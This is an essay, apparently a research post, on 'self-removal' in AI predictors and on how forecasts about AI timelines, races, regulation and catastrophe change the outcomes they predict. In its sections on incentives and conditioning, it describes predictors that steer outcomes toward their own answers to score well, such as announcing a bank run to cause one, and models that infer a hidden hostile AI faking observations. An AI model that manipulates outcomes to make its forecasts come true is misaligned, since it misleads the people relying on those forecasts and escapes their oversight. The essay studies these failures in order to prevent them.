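# Forecasting AI progress and AI governance with a predictor that influences both

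## Self-removal, and why questions about AI are the hard case

A predictor is an AI system that gives probabilities for statements about the world and takes no other action. Some researchers have proposed predictors as a safer kind of advanced AI, arguing that a system that only answers questions has few ways to do harm. It can still change the world, because people read its answers and act on them. Some designers would therefore use self-removal, which means having the predictor answer as if it, or its answer, were absent from the world or had no effect on it. Self-removal makes answers to some questions hardly any less useful, but it makes answers to most questions about the future of AI much less useful.

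Suppose a predictor with a strong record gives a 70% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and the forecast becomes public. Investors who had planned to wait put money into automated research now. A laboratory that thought it had ten years moves computing power from its products to the same research. A legislature revives a bill to restrict automated research, and some researchers refuse to work on automation. The first two reactions bring the date closer and the other two push it back. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, but the 70% accounts for neither, since it describes the world before anyone had read the forecast.

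A forecast is self-fulfilling when announcing it makes it correct, and self-defeating when announcing it makes it wrong. The standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whom *Performative Power in Science* cites. Customers hear a prediction that their bank will fail and all withdraw their money at once, which makes the bank fail. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give an example of a self-defeating forecast in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. Machine-learning researchers call both kinds performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys their work on it.

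*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports some direct evidence that people shift their behaviour towards an AI's forecasts. In one experiment, 201 participants made the same choice five times, and after each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI never updated its predictions, but participants changed their behaviour in ways that depended on how it predicted, and its accuracy rose as a result. An observer who looked only at its track record would have concluded that the AI was good at forecasting. These were individuals making small choices, so we can't infer from the experiment how far a forecast would shift the decisions of a laboratory or a parliament.

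### The reaction function and the error

If a predictor announces probability p for an event, the reaction function g gives the event's true probability, g(p), once people have heard p. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces this idea to economists' work in 1954, by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, on whether a public prediction can ever be correct.

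Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a worked example. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Their reaction function is

g(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing 30% makes the true probability 24.6%, because a fairly reassuring forecast reassures people further. Announcing 75% makes it 77.2%. The announced and true probabilities are equal at exactly 10%, 60% and 90%, which are called self-consistent answers.

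The removed answer is the probability the predictor gives under self-removal. The actual-world answer is the true probability when the predictor is present and people read its answer. The error of self-removal is the actual-world answer minus the removed answer. If the removed answer to the 2028 question is 40%, and publishing it raises the true probability to 55%, the error is +15 points. If publishing it instead frightens governments into a moratorium, and the true probability drops to 30%, the error is −10 points.

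More training does not shrink this error, because it does not come from a lack of skill. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network learned only from occasions when nobody saw its answer. When investors did see it, a company's profit came to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. If a company would have earned 6 with nobody seeing the forecast, and the network correctly predicted 6, showing investors that forecast raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the error on unread answers fell to zero, but the error on read answers did not, because a correct forecast of b for the unread case always leads to a profit of 1.3b when investors read it.

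Heitzig objects to self-removal because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false from the moment of asking. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, an answer given under that premise describes the wrong world. The objection is right, but how much it matters in a given case depends on the size of the error, which can range from negligible to larger than the forecast itself.

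### Intervention and conditioning

"Suppose the predictor announces 90%" can mean two things, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

Suppose a respected predictor announces a 90% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. A reader who learns of this has two reasons to expect automation by then. The announcement will move money and people toward that goal, and the predictor presumably had evidence for a number that high, such as strong results inside AI laboratories. Taking both into account is called conditioning on the announcement, which means updating beliefs about its causes as well as its effects.

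Now suppose an engineer replaces the predictor's output with 90%, whatever the system had computed. Investors who don't know about the change react exactly as before, but anyone who does know learns nothing about the laboratories from the number, because it no longer depends on the evidence. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention. It changes the variable's effects but gives us no evidence about its causes. Statisticians write this one as do(answer = 90%).

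The reaction function should be read as an intervention. It is meant to isolate the announcement's effect on the outcome from any evidence the announcement gives about that outcome. Boeken and colleagues therefore define a forecast F of an outcome Y as correct when F equals the probability of Y given do(F).

Self-removal has the same ambiguity. If a predictor treats "no capable predictor exists in 2028" as evidence, it will infer that AI research went badly before then and lower its forecast of automation for a reason the designer didn't intend. The wording of a removal has to rule out this inference.

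### Why designers want it anyway

Someone might ask for self-removal, even if it makes answers wrong, because they worry about what a predictor might do if it were rewarded for being right.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who has to forecast his own team's result. He can forecast a loss and then throw the game. A predictor can influence outcomes through the people who read its forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system which maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. And where several different answers would each come true if announced, even a system whose only goal is accuracy effectively chooses among futures.

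The bank-run function shows how bad the pick can be. Suppose the newspaper's AI is penalised by the squared gap between its forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run). If it announces 10%, the true probability of a run is 10% and the expected penalty is 0.09. Announcing 60% is also accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.24 because the outcome is harder to predict when the odds are nearly even. If it announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest anywhere on the curve. So a system that minimised this penalty would announce a certain run and largely cause one, overstating the danger by more than five points, even though it could have given the honest and calmer forecast of 10%.

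Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem generalises beyond one example. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But for every such rule, there are reaction functions under which the highest-scoring report is not honest, even when exactly one self-consistent answer exists. In their toy simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Their forecaster accounts for its own influence when maximising its score. A given training method may or may not produce such a forecaster, and most of the design work goes into making sure that it doesn't.

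Self-removal is the bluntest way to keep a predictor from steering events toward its own answers. If the question concerns a world in which nobody hears the answer, the answer cannot make itself true, so the predictor gains nothing by steering. Armstrong and O'Rourke get this effect by rewarding the system only on withheld rounds, when its answer stays hidden until the event is settled. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building it into the question by asking for predictions in a simulated world where the AI "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world".

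### The Scientist AI and its dilemma

That 2025 proposal belongs to the Scientist AI, a design for a highly capable system without goals. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing the system, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The article describes the system as still under construction.

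*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies that training should push the system's central component, called the Predictor, towards a Bayesian posterior. Computing this posterior means starting from a broad prior, which assigns initial probabilities to possible explanations of the world, and reweighting those explanations by how well they account for a fixed body of data. The prior and the data together determine one right target for each question.

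The safety of the design depends on consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers therefore may not choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release, even though most customers would choose a forecaster that way. The observed consequences of a released answer can enter the data for a future training run as ordinary facts, but they can't count for or against the version that gave the answer.

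*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), an overview that LawZero published in March 2026, presents a dilemma that bears on whether such a system also needs self-removal. If a predictor ignores its own influence, it risks systematic error, but if it takes that influence into account, it may have an incentive to select outputs that make themselves come true.

A system that ignores its own influence will make errors however it was trained, because its estimate leaves out a real cause, but a system that knows its influence has an incentive to use it only if something rewards the results. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore suggest training the system only on questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output q?", for many values of q. The system learns the whole reaction function and is never rewarded for choosing a convenient point on it.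 Such a question is an intervention, since it sets the answer to a stated value rather than removing it from the world. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate replies to these questions remains an open problem. Only one answer to each question is ever released, so no one can observe what the others would have done.

LawZero's longer technical paper, in the version dated July 2026, takes the same approach. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to model its own released answers as interventions, with no training signal flowing back through them. A user could ask for the probability of automated research by the end of 2028 given that the system releases 70%, and then again given that it releases 20%. Separate software around the Predictor, which its designers can audit, decides which number to release or abstains. Releasing a number still involves choosing among futures, but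 the software makes that choice instead of the Predictor.

Self-removal is therefore one of several options in LawZero's work, not its settled design. Someone who receives a probability from a system of this kind can't assume that self-removal was applied, and has to find out which question the system was given.

### From asteroids to AI

For many questions none of this matters. Ask a predictor where a known asteroid will be on a given date, and the reaction function is flat: whatever the system announces, gravity does the same thing. The removed answer and the actual-world answer coincide, and self-removal is free. (The exception is an asteroid on course for Earth with enough warning for someone to deflect it, where the forecast could well be self-defeating.)

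Questions about AI differ from other questions in two ways. Their outcomes depend on decisions by people who follow AI forecasts closely, often a small number of people with large budgets. The predictor is also an advanced AI, so its existence is part of the subject. A forecast for a world without the predictor's answer leaves out readers' reactions to it, and one for a world without the whole system also leaves out the system's other effects. Those effects could be large by its designers' account. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed three main uses for the Scientist AI: speeding up science, checking the actions of other AI systems before they take effect, and helping to build still more capable AI safely.

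Four families of question are exposed in this way.

A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach some level of ability, such as fully automated research. Readers respond by changing how much money and effort they put into AI and how they restrict it, which affects the timeline. A predictor that helps researchers also shortens the timeline directly, even if nobody asks it about timelines.

A forecast of an AI race predicts which developer or country will reach a given AI capability first, and by how much. There are few contestants, and each learns about the others from the forecast. A contestant that hears its rival is a year ahead may cut safety testing to catch up, give up, or offer a deal. Any of these responses changes the forecast for everyone.

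A predictor may be asked whether a legislature will pass a given rule on AI and whether developers will comply. A forecast that a bill has a 15% chance of passing can lead its sponsors to drop it or its supporters to campaign harder. The predictor's existence can also affect whether a law passes, since a law requiring independent checks on dangerous systems is easier to pass once there is a tool that can do them.

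**Catastrophe.** These forecasts estimate the probability that AI will cause a disaster of a given scale by a given date. People publish them hoping to be wrong, so when a warning succeeds, the outcome falls far below the forecast. If self-removal also deletes a predictor that was screening other systems' actions, the resulting forecast describes a world with neither the warning nor the safeguard, and may be far higher than the actual risk.

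## Say exactly what is removed from the world

"Answer as if you weren't there" can mean at least five things, which can lead to very different probabilities on questions about AI. The asker might want the system to assume that nobody reads this one answer, that nobody reads any of its answers, that the developer never deployed it, that no system of its kind exists, or that no powerful AI exists.

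These removals differ in how much of the predictor's influence they remove. A predictor can affect the course of AI in four ways. People react to its published forecasts. Researchers use its answers to choose experiments and fix designs. Competitors copy it by obtaining its weights (the numbers a network learns in training), following its developer's papers, or training their own systems on its answers. Its existence is also evidence that such systems are feasible, which can attract money and rivals even if nobody asks it a question.

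### Five removals, from narrow to broad

If nobody reads this answer, the predictor still answers everything else, and only the effect of one announcement is removed. Someone deciding whether to publish a forecast needs this version, because it gives the probability if the forecast stays unpublished. It is also easy to express in LawZero's design. Bengio and colleagues include a special output, "noprediction", for when the system abstains, so an asker can set the output for one question to "noprediction" by intervention and ask what follows. The asker should also specify whether outsiders know about the abstention, since a public refusal to forecast a catastrophe could alarm people as much as a published probability would.

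In this version, the supposedly forecast-free world can still contain a published forecast if the operator asks the same question again tomorrow and publishes that answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post that presented Armstrong and O'Rorke's designs, suggested having the system assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one.

If nobody reads any of the answers, nearly all of the help with research disappears too, because a predictor can only help by answering. Rivals can no longer train on its answers either. But its weights can still leak, its developer's papers still circulate, and everyone still knows that the system exists. This version suits someone who wants to know how the service as a whole affects AI timelines, or what would happen if it stopped answering.

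Suppose instead that the developer trained the predictor but never deployed it. Outsiders can't use it, see its track record or download its weights. Employees still know that the system works and can take its methods to a rival, so some copying can still happen and there is still some evidence that such a system is feasible. This version fits the question of whether releasing the system was a good idea. The definition of "deployed" should say whether internal use counts, because a laboratory can use a system internally for months before selling it, and using it for AI research may shift a timeline more than anything customers do.

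A world with no systems of the predictor's kind lacks all four influences from every such system. It suits the historical question of how AI would have developed if nobody had built predictors like this one. How much this removes depends on how the asker defines the kind. Excluding only "systems built to LawZero's specification" removes little. The definition "AI systems that forecast as well as a professional" also covers any general-purpose language model that forecasts that well, so it could remove much of the industry the question was about.

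The broadest option is to remove all powerful AI from the world. This makes sense for questions about what people could do unaided, such as how they would design a better solar cell. But it removes the subject of most questions about AI. In a world without powerful AI, the probability of fully automated AI research by 2029 is zero by definition, and nobody wins a race to build powerful AI. We could still ask about legislation, since a parliament can regulate something that doesn't exist yet, but we would learn little from the answer about how a parliament would respond to powerful AI that exists.

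| Removal | Announced answers | Help with research | Copying | Evidence of feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads this answer | Deletes one | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Nobody reads any answer | Deletes all | Deletes nearly all | Deletes training on its answers, keeps leaks and papers | Keeps most |
| Developer never deployed it | Deletes all | Deletes all, if "deployed" includes internal use | Keeps what insiders pass on | Keeps what insiders know |
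| No system of its kind exists | Deletes for the whole kind | Deletes for the whole kind | Deletes for the whole kind | Deletes for the whole kind |
| No powerful AI exists | Deletes for all powerful AI | Deletes for all powerful AI | Deletes for all powerful AI | Deletes for all powerful AI |

### Deleting the predictor or learning that it is absent

A predictor can treat any of the five removals as an intervention or as conditioning, so we also have to specify which. An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ.

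Suppose AI progress is either fast (prior probability 0.6) or slow (0.4). Somebody builds a powerful predictor with probability 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. If progress is fast, automated AI research arrives by 2029 with probability 0.8 if the predictor exists and 0.7 if it doesn't. If progress is slow, the probability is 0.1 with or without the predictor.

We know that the predictor exists, which is evidence of fast progress. Fast progress together with a predictor has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and slow progress together with a predictor has probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. So the probability of fast progress, given the predictor, is 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.871. The actual-world answer is

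0.871 × 0.8 + 0.129 × 0.1 = 0.71.

Now delete the predictor by intervention. What we have learned about the pace of progress still counts, so 0.871 stays where it is. Only the 0.8 drops to 0.7:

0.871 × 0.7 + 0.129 × 0.1 = 0.62.

Conditioning on the predictor's absence means reasoning like someone who looks around and finds that nobody has built one. Fast progress without a predictor has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and slow progress without one has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability of fast progress is now 0.06 / 0.38 = 0.158, and the forecast becomes

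0.158 × 0.7 + 0.842 × 0.1 = 0.19.

In this example, the predictor adds 9 points to the chance of automated research (71 minus 62). Anyone who mistook 19% for the forecast with the predictor's answer removed would credit the predictor with 52 points. The other 43 points come from the inference that a world without a predictor is probably one where AI research went slowly. The 19% forecast is correct for people in such a world, but our world has a predictor.

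A subtler mistake is to delete the predictor by intervention but start from the prior, ignoring what we have already learned from the predictor's existence. That gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%. To get 62%, the predictor has to update on everything known, including its own existence, then delete itself while leaving the past unchanged, and then forecast forward from there. This requires a causal model, which is an account of what causes what. A table of correlations between predictors and progress wouldn't be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that such a model gives probabilities for counterfactual claims as well as predicting the effects of interventions. The same confusion spoils many forecasts about policies, because governments adopt policies for reasons.

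Bengio and colleagues require that intervening to set one of the system's released outputs change the Predictor's probabilities only for later events. If the asker sets every output to "noprediction", the 87% probability that progress so far has been fast must stay the same. The researchers suggest teaching this with training statements written in do() notation and with toy situations in which a prediction affects the result. The requirement covers only the system's own outputs, so an asker who removes a whole kind of system from the world would have to check separately that the Predictor handles that properly.

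Removing the predictor at random can also close the gap. Suppose the developer has finished the predictor and tosses a coin, switching it off if the coin lands tails. Tails is no evidence about the pace of AI progress, so even a system that can only condition will keep the 87% and arrive at 62%. Withheld rounds therefore work best when they are chosen at random. The method suits narrow removals, since nobody can randomize whether a whole class of technology exists.

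### A rival's predictor fills the gap

The example used 0.7 on the assumption that nothing replaced the predictor. But if progress is fast enough for one developer to build such a system, other developers are probably close to building one too. Suppose that in the fast world a rival would have supplied an equally useful predictor with probability 0.8. The chance of automated research in that world is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78, and the removed answer rises from 62% to 69%. This reduces the predictor's contribution from 9 percentage points to about 2.

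Both figures are valid, but for different questions. A funder deciding whether to pay for this particular system should want 69%, the answer to what that system changes. 62% is the answer to what such systems change as a group, which matters more to a regulator considering a rule for all of them. The wording of the question has to specify whether rivals respond to the gap left by removing the system.

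A predictor that leaves only itself out of the world can still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast by modelling a rival. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post from 2019, describes a predictor A that leaves itself out, but its model of the world includes another predictor, B, with an excellent record. Someone important is about to consult B and act on its forecast. A drafts a story of the future and revises it until it is as plausible as possible. Stories in which B is wrong look implausible, so A changes B's forecast to match the outcome. That changes what the important person does, and therefore the outcome, so A revises again. It stops at a story in which B's forecast makes itself true, and announces that story as its own forecast. The post's author conceded in the comments that this wouldn't happen every time, but argued that such a story would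 be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it.

The post's remedy is to specify that people also ignore all existing and future "superpredictors". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI at all. Other systems may try to anticipate what the removed predictor would have answered, and a predictor may treat the outputs of similarly trained systems as a stand-in for its own.

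For questions about AI, removing the systems themselves is worse than the problem it is meant to solve, because it removes the thing being forecast. The better compromise is to assume that people ignore every predictor's forecasts while the systems keep operating. This stops forecasts from fulfilling themselves and keeps AI in the imagined world. Its weakness is that people in that world behave oddly.

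### When the removal starts and stops

A predictor that came out two years ago has already had some of its effect. If the removal starts today, the experiments and investments it prompted remain. If half of its effect in the fast world has already happened, the relevant probability is 0.75 instead of 0.7, and the removed answer is 67% instead of 62%. If the removal starts on the release date, the forecaster has to estimate how the past two years would have gone without the predictor. If it starts before training, the developer would have used its chips and staff for something else, possibly a system that speeds up AI research more than the predictor does.

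Today is usually the best starting date, because it doesn't contradict the known past. An earlier date can conflict with what the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data up to 2022 and prompted to suppose a nuclear war in 2020, which its training data shows didn't happen. The model might make predictions as if the war had happened, but it might also treat the text as fiction or infer that somebody tampered with the record. Training only on older data doesn't fully solve this, because the model's existence is still evidence of what happened later. The model could then produce histories that always lead to its own creation, regardless of what the user asked it to leave out.

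The removal also needs an end date, normally the date the event settles. If several predictors forecast overlapping periods and each leaves out only its own answer, each forecast still depends on what the next predictor publishes. Removing all their answers from when the question is asked until the outcome is settled prevents this dependence.

### Worlds that stop making sense

Removing a predictor leaves its surroundings in place, so a company still has a large data centre and hundreds of engineers but has produced nothing with them. This oddity doesn't matter under a proper intervention. But a system that conditions on the predictor's absence will infer an explanation for the oddity, and that explanation can dominate the forecast.

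Hubinger and colleagues treat a large language model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" on the world would record, where the cameras are the process that collects its training text. A prompt then works as an observation for the model to condition on. To condition on "no AI exists", a user has to supply observations that make it likely, because a prompt can't set the fact directly.

Their main proposal is to have such a model predict what people would produce without AI, such as the results of human researchers working on AI safety. They exclude AI because the model may otherwise predict what a dangerous AI would write. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game was two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a machine. The same will be true of good research as AI improves. When they had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write an essay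 on the future of AI and then name the author, it answered "an AI writer", although its later training may have biased it towards that answer.

To make powerful AI unlikely in the imagined world, they consider conditions such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a collapse in supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. They warn that an unlikely condition makes the model infer something strange. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden, hostile superintelligence already existing, and suppose such a system could fake whatever observations the asker supplies. If the condition has a 1 in 10 chance of arising in the ordinary way, the hidden AI accounts for only about 1% of the worlds that fit it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the hidden AI accounts for about 91% of them, and the model will mostly be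 predicting what that AI would write. The result depends on the model's probabilities, and a model that understands international politics better than we do may assign our favourite scenario a much lower probability than we would.

Imagining that people ignore a powerful predictor has the same problem. People don't usually do that, so the model may treat a deceptive AI that has already taken over as the most likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to have people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator produces a certain number, and then to condition on that number. This helps for the same reason as the coin toss, but only if the model treats the number as random, and it may instead treat it as evidence that someone rigged the generator. The researchers remain pessimistic about this approach overall.

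They also allow for a milder outcome, in which the model infers that other, unstated parts of the world differ in ways that make the condition unremarkable. That would ease the worry about hostile AI, but the unstated differences would still distort the forecast. For example, if the model infers that chip factories have burned down, its AI timeline will mostly reflect the loss of those factories.

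### "If there were no AGIs in the world"

The best-known wording of a broad removal comes from *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He proposed asking a system only questions that begin along the lines of "If there were no AGIs in the world", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. One of his examples asks how a human would then be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The wording was meant to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies and to steer answers towards the sort of cure people would recognise and want. Byrnes also proposed that developers fix the training data in advance, freeze the system after training, and let it do nothing but answer questions.

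One commenter objected that a system trained to predict human text will answer a question about curing Alzheimer's by repeating what people have said about it. Byrnes replied that filling in the missing result in a biology paper rewards understanding biology, so one could ask about an experiment that nobody has run. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because a good predictor of human writing will be unreliable wherever that writing is unreliable. Much of what people have written about the future of AI is unreliable.

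Byrnes also points out, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, that a system that knows a lot about the world can work out that it is an AI and that people are using its answers, even if nothing in its training showed it this directly. He wrote that keeping it from learning what AGIs are "seems utterly impossible". He had earlier hoped for a system that doesn't know it exists, but a commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* objected that nobody knows how to build one. So the system has to treat "no AGIs" as a supposition, separate from what it knows about itself, and the wording alone can't make it do so.

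The system may also confuse causes with effects. If x is likely, y is unlikely, and the system learns that x causes y, it should usually raise its probability for y. Byrnes worried that it would sometimes lower its probability for x instead. This is another form of the 62% and 19% mistake. When asked about a world with no AGIs, the system finds the consequences implausible and changes the history that led up to them. By 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes regarded this as an ordinary reasoning error that training would tend to correct. He had also lost his enthusiasm for the original proposal, mainly because he no longer expected prediction alone to produce AGI. That doubt about the system doesn't affect how good the wording is.

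A commenter on the superpredictor post needed a removal that covered rivals and suggested a world with "no superpredictors or AGIs". The author answered, "Could work." It could work for questions about Alzheimer's or solar cells, but any removal this broad is a problem for AI timelines, because a world without AGIs has no date on which AGI arrives.

### How to word a removal

Someone writing a removal should settle these points before asking for a number:

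- Name the system and its version. If the removal covers a kind of system, give a test that decides which systems belong to it.
- Choose the narrowest removal that serves the decision. For whether to publish a forecast, that is nearly always "nobody reads this answer", extended to repeats of the same question.
- Go through announced answers, help with research, copying and evidence of feasibility, and write down which of them stay.
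- Give a start date and an end date, and state that everything before the start date stays as it was.
- Say whether rivals react to the gap, and whether people read the rivals' forecasts.
- Give the absence a dull cause that has nothing to do with AI progress, such as a random draw.
- Check that the event could still happen in the world that remains.

A question that follows these rules might be: "Suppose that, because of a random draw, nobody, including the developer's staff, reads any output of system X from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029. Nothing before 2027 changes. Other developers keep working and react as they normally would, and people still read other systems' forecasts. What is the probability that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2029?" The forecaster still has to estimate system X's effect on research speed, ideally from measurements, but it's clear which effect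 is meant.

Several signs suggest that a removal has gone wrong:

- The probabilities for past events move. Ask how fast AI progress was up to the start date, with and without the removal. In the worked example the answer should be 87% both times. If it falls to 16%, the system is conditioning.
- The reasoning explains the missing predictor with a war, a ban, a fraud or a hidden AI.
- The answer is 0% or close to it because the removal took away the thing in question.
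- Two wordings that should mean the same removal produce clearly different numbers.
- The forecast leans on what some other predictor will announce, when the asker meant to remove all such announcements.

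## Estimate the error in a forecast of when AI research will be automated

To estimate how far self-removal shifts a timeline forecast, we need to know how much research remains, how much the predictor speeds it up, what would replace the predictor, and how people would react to the announced date. The calculation is simple once we know these. The speed-up is the hardest to measure, and most published figures for it are not for predictors but for coding agents, which write and run software for a researcher.

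### A worked example

Suppose four years of research remain before AI research is fully automated, at the pace researchers would keep up without the predictor. The predictor raises that pace 1.6 times, so the work takes 4 / 1.6 = 2.5 years. (All these numbers are invented.)

Without the predictor, a rival's tool might arrive after a year and do the same job, but raise the pace only 1.4 times. Researchers would do one year of work in the first year and the other three years of work in 3 / 1.4 = 2.1 years, so the date would be 3.1 years away. If we also remove the rival's tool and all others like it, the date is 4 years away.

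These dates leave out any reaction to the forecast. Suppose announcing a date only 2.5 years away has a 40% chance of causing a six-month pause in AI research. The date is then 2.5 years away with 60% probability and 3 years away with 40% probability, for an average of 2.7 years. The error is still the actual-world answer minus the removed answer, so a negative error means the removed date is too late.

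| What the forecaster removes | Removed date | Actual-world date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading this answer | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | +0.2 years (2 months too early) |
| The predictor, with a rival filling the gap | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | −0.4 years (5 months too late) |
| The whole class of such tools | 4 years | 2.7 years | −1.3 years (16 months too late) |

In general, if W years of work remain, the predictor multiplies the pace by s, a rival's tool multiplies it by r after d years, and the announcement has probability q of causing a pause of length L, the error from removing the predictor is

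W/s + qL − [d + (W − d)/r].

The same error can look far worse in a forecast of the probability of automation by a deadline than in a forecast of the date. In this example, the true probability of automation within 2.75 years is 60%. Removing only the announcement changes it to 100%, and removing the predictor changes it to 0%. The changes are smaller in real forecasts, which spread their uncertainty over several years, but they are still largest when the deadline falls between the date forecast after the removal and the actual date.

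### Too late, too early or close enough

A removed date is too late when the predictor's help, which it leaves out, saves more time than people's reactions to the forecast would add. In the example, the predictor saves 0.64 years compared with waiting for the rival's tool. If the pause has a 40% chance of happening, it would have to last about 19 months to cancel that saving on average. With a longer pause, the removed date would be too early.

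The removed date is also too early when the forecaster removes only the announcement and people would have reacted to it with caution, as in the first row of the table. It is too early as well if the predictor slows AI research, for instance because a laboratory uses the predictor to screen new systems and holds back the ones it flags. An announcement that attracts investment makes the removed date too late.

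The error is small in several situations. If a rival's equally good tool would arrive within a month, removing the predictor moves the date by 11 days. If only three months of work remain, removing the whole class of predictors moves it by about five weeks. A predictor also has little effect either way if few people consult it, or if it speeds up only work that wasn't delaying progress, such as writing code while everyone waits for a data centre.

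### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed public measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which staff of the AI evaluation group METR wrote after eleven weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

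The estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and including other laboratories' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

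The forecast date depends heavily on where in that range the speed-up falls. If the remaining work would take four years without AI's help, a speed-up of 1.1 would bring automation in 3.6 years and a speed-up of 2.9 would bring it in 1.4. Removing AI's help would therefore delay automation by about four months at the low end of the range and more than two and a half years at the high end.

Estimates of how much faster individual researchers work are much higher than the overall speedup and don't belong in this calculation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means finding better algorithms perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally (in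 a Cobb–Douglas model), labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough guess is that doubling the overall pace today takes a 10-fold speedup in labour. Dividing four years of work by 10 would give a date less than five months away, whereas the corresponding doubled pace gives two years.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits that guess, but self-reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's figure for merged code, which was eight times as much per contributor per day as in 2021–2024.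 Under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, also measures how well agents do the work researchers give them. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but results vary widely by task. Their success rate is 79% at monitoring training runs, but they fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These rates don't measure how much agents speed up research, because the tasks they fail at can hold up everything else.

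Forum commenter Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, thought the same report should lower our confidence in METR's estimate, because OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, we would expect clearer signs of it at a close competitor. This objection is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress if researchers are choosing better ones. The number may also have levelled off because computing power limits how many experiments they can run. In that case, a predictor that picks better experiments might help more than another coding agent.

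So far, AI does little of that picking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the agents' output by type of work. Code made up the largest share in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably by August. High-level planning remained a very small share, and people still judged which ideas to pursue. Nearly all of the measured help therefore comes from systems that act, which a predictor by definition doesn't do. METR's figure is thus of little use for estimating the size of the error if we remove a predictor but leave the coding agents at work.

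### Help from prediction alone

A predictor can speed up research by forecasting which experiments will work, so that researchers run fewer that fail. Two studies have tested this ability on AI research.

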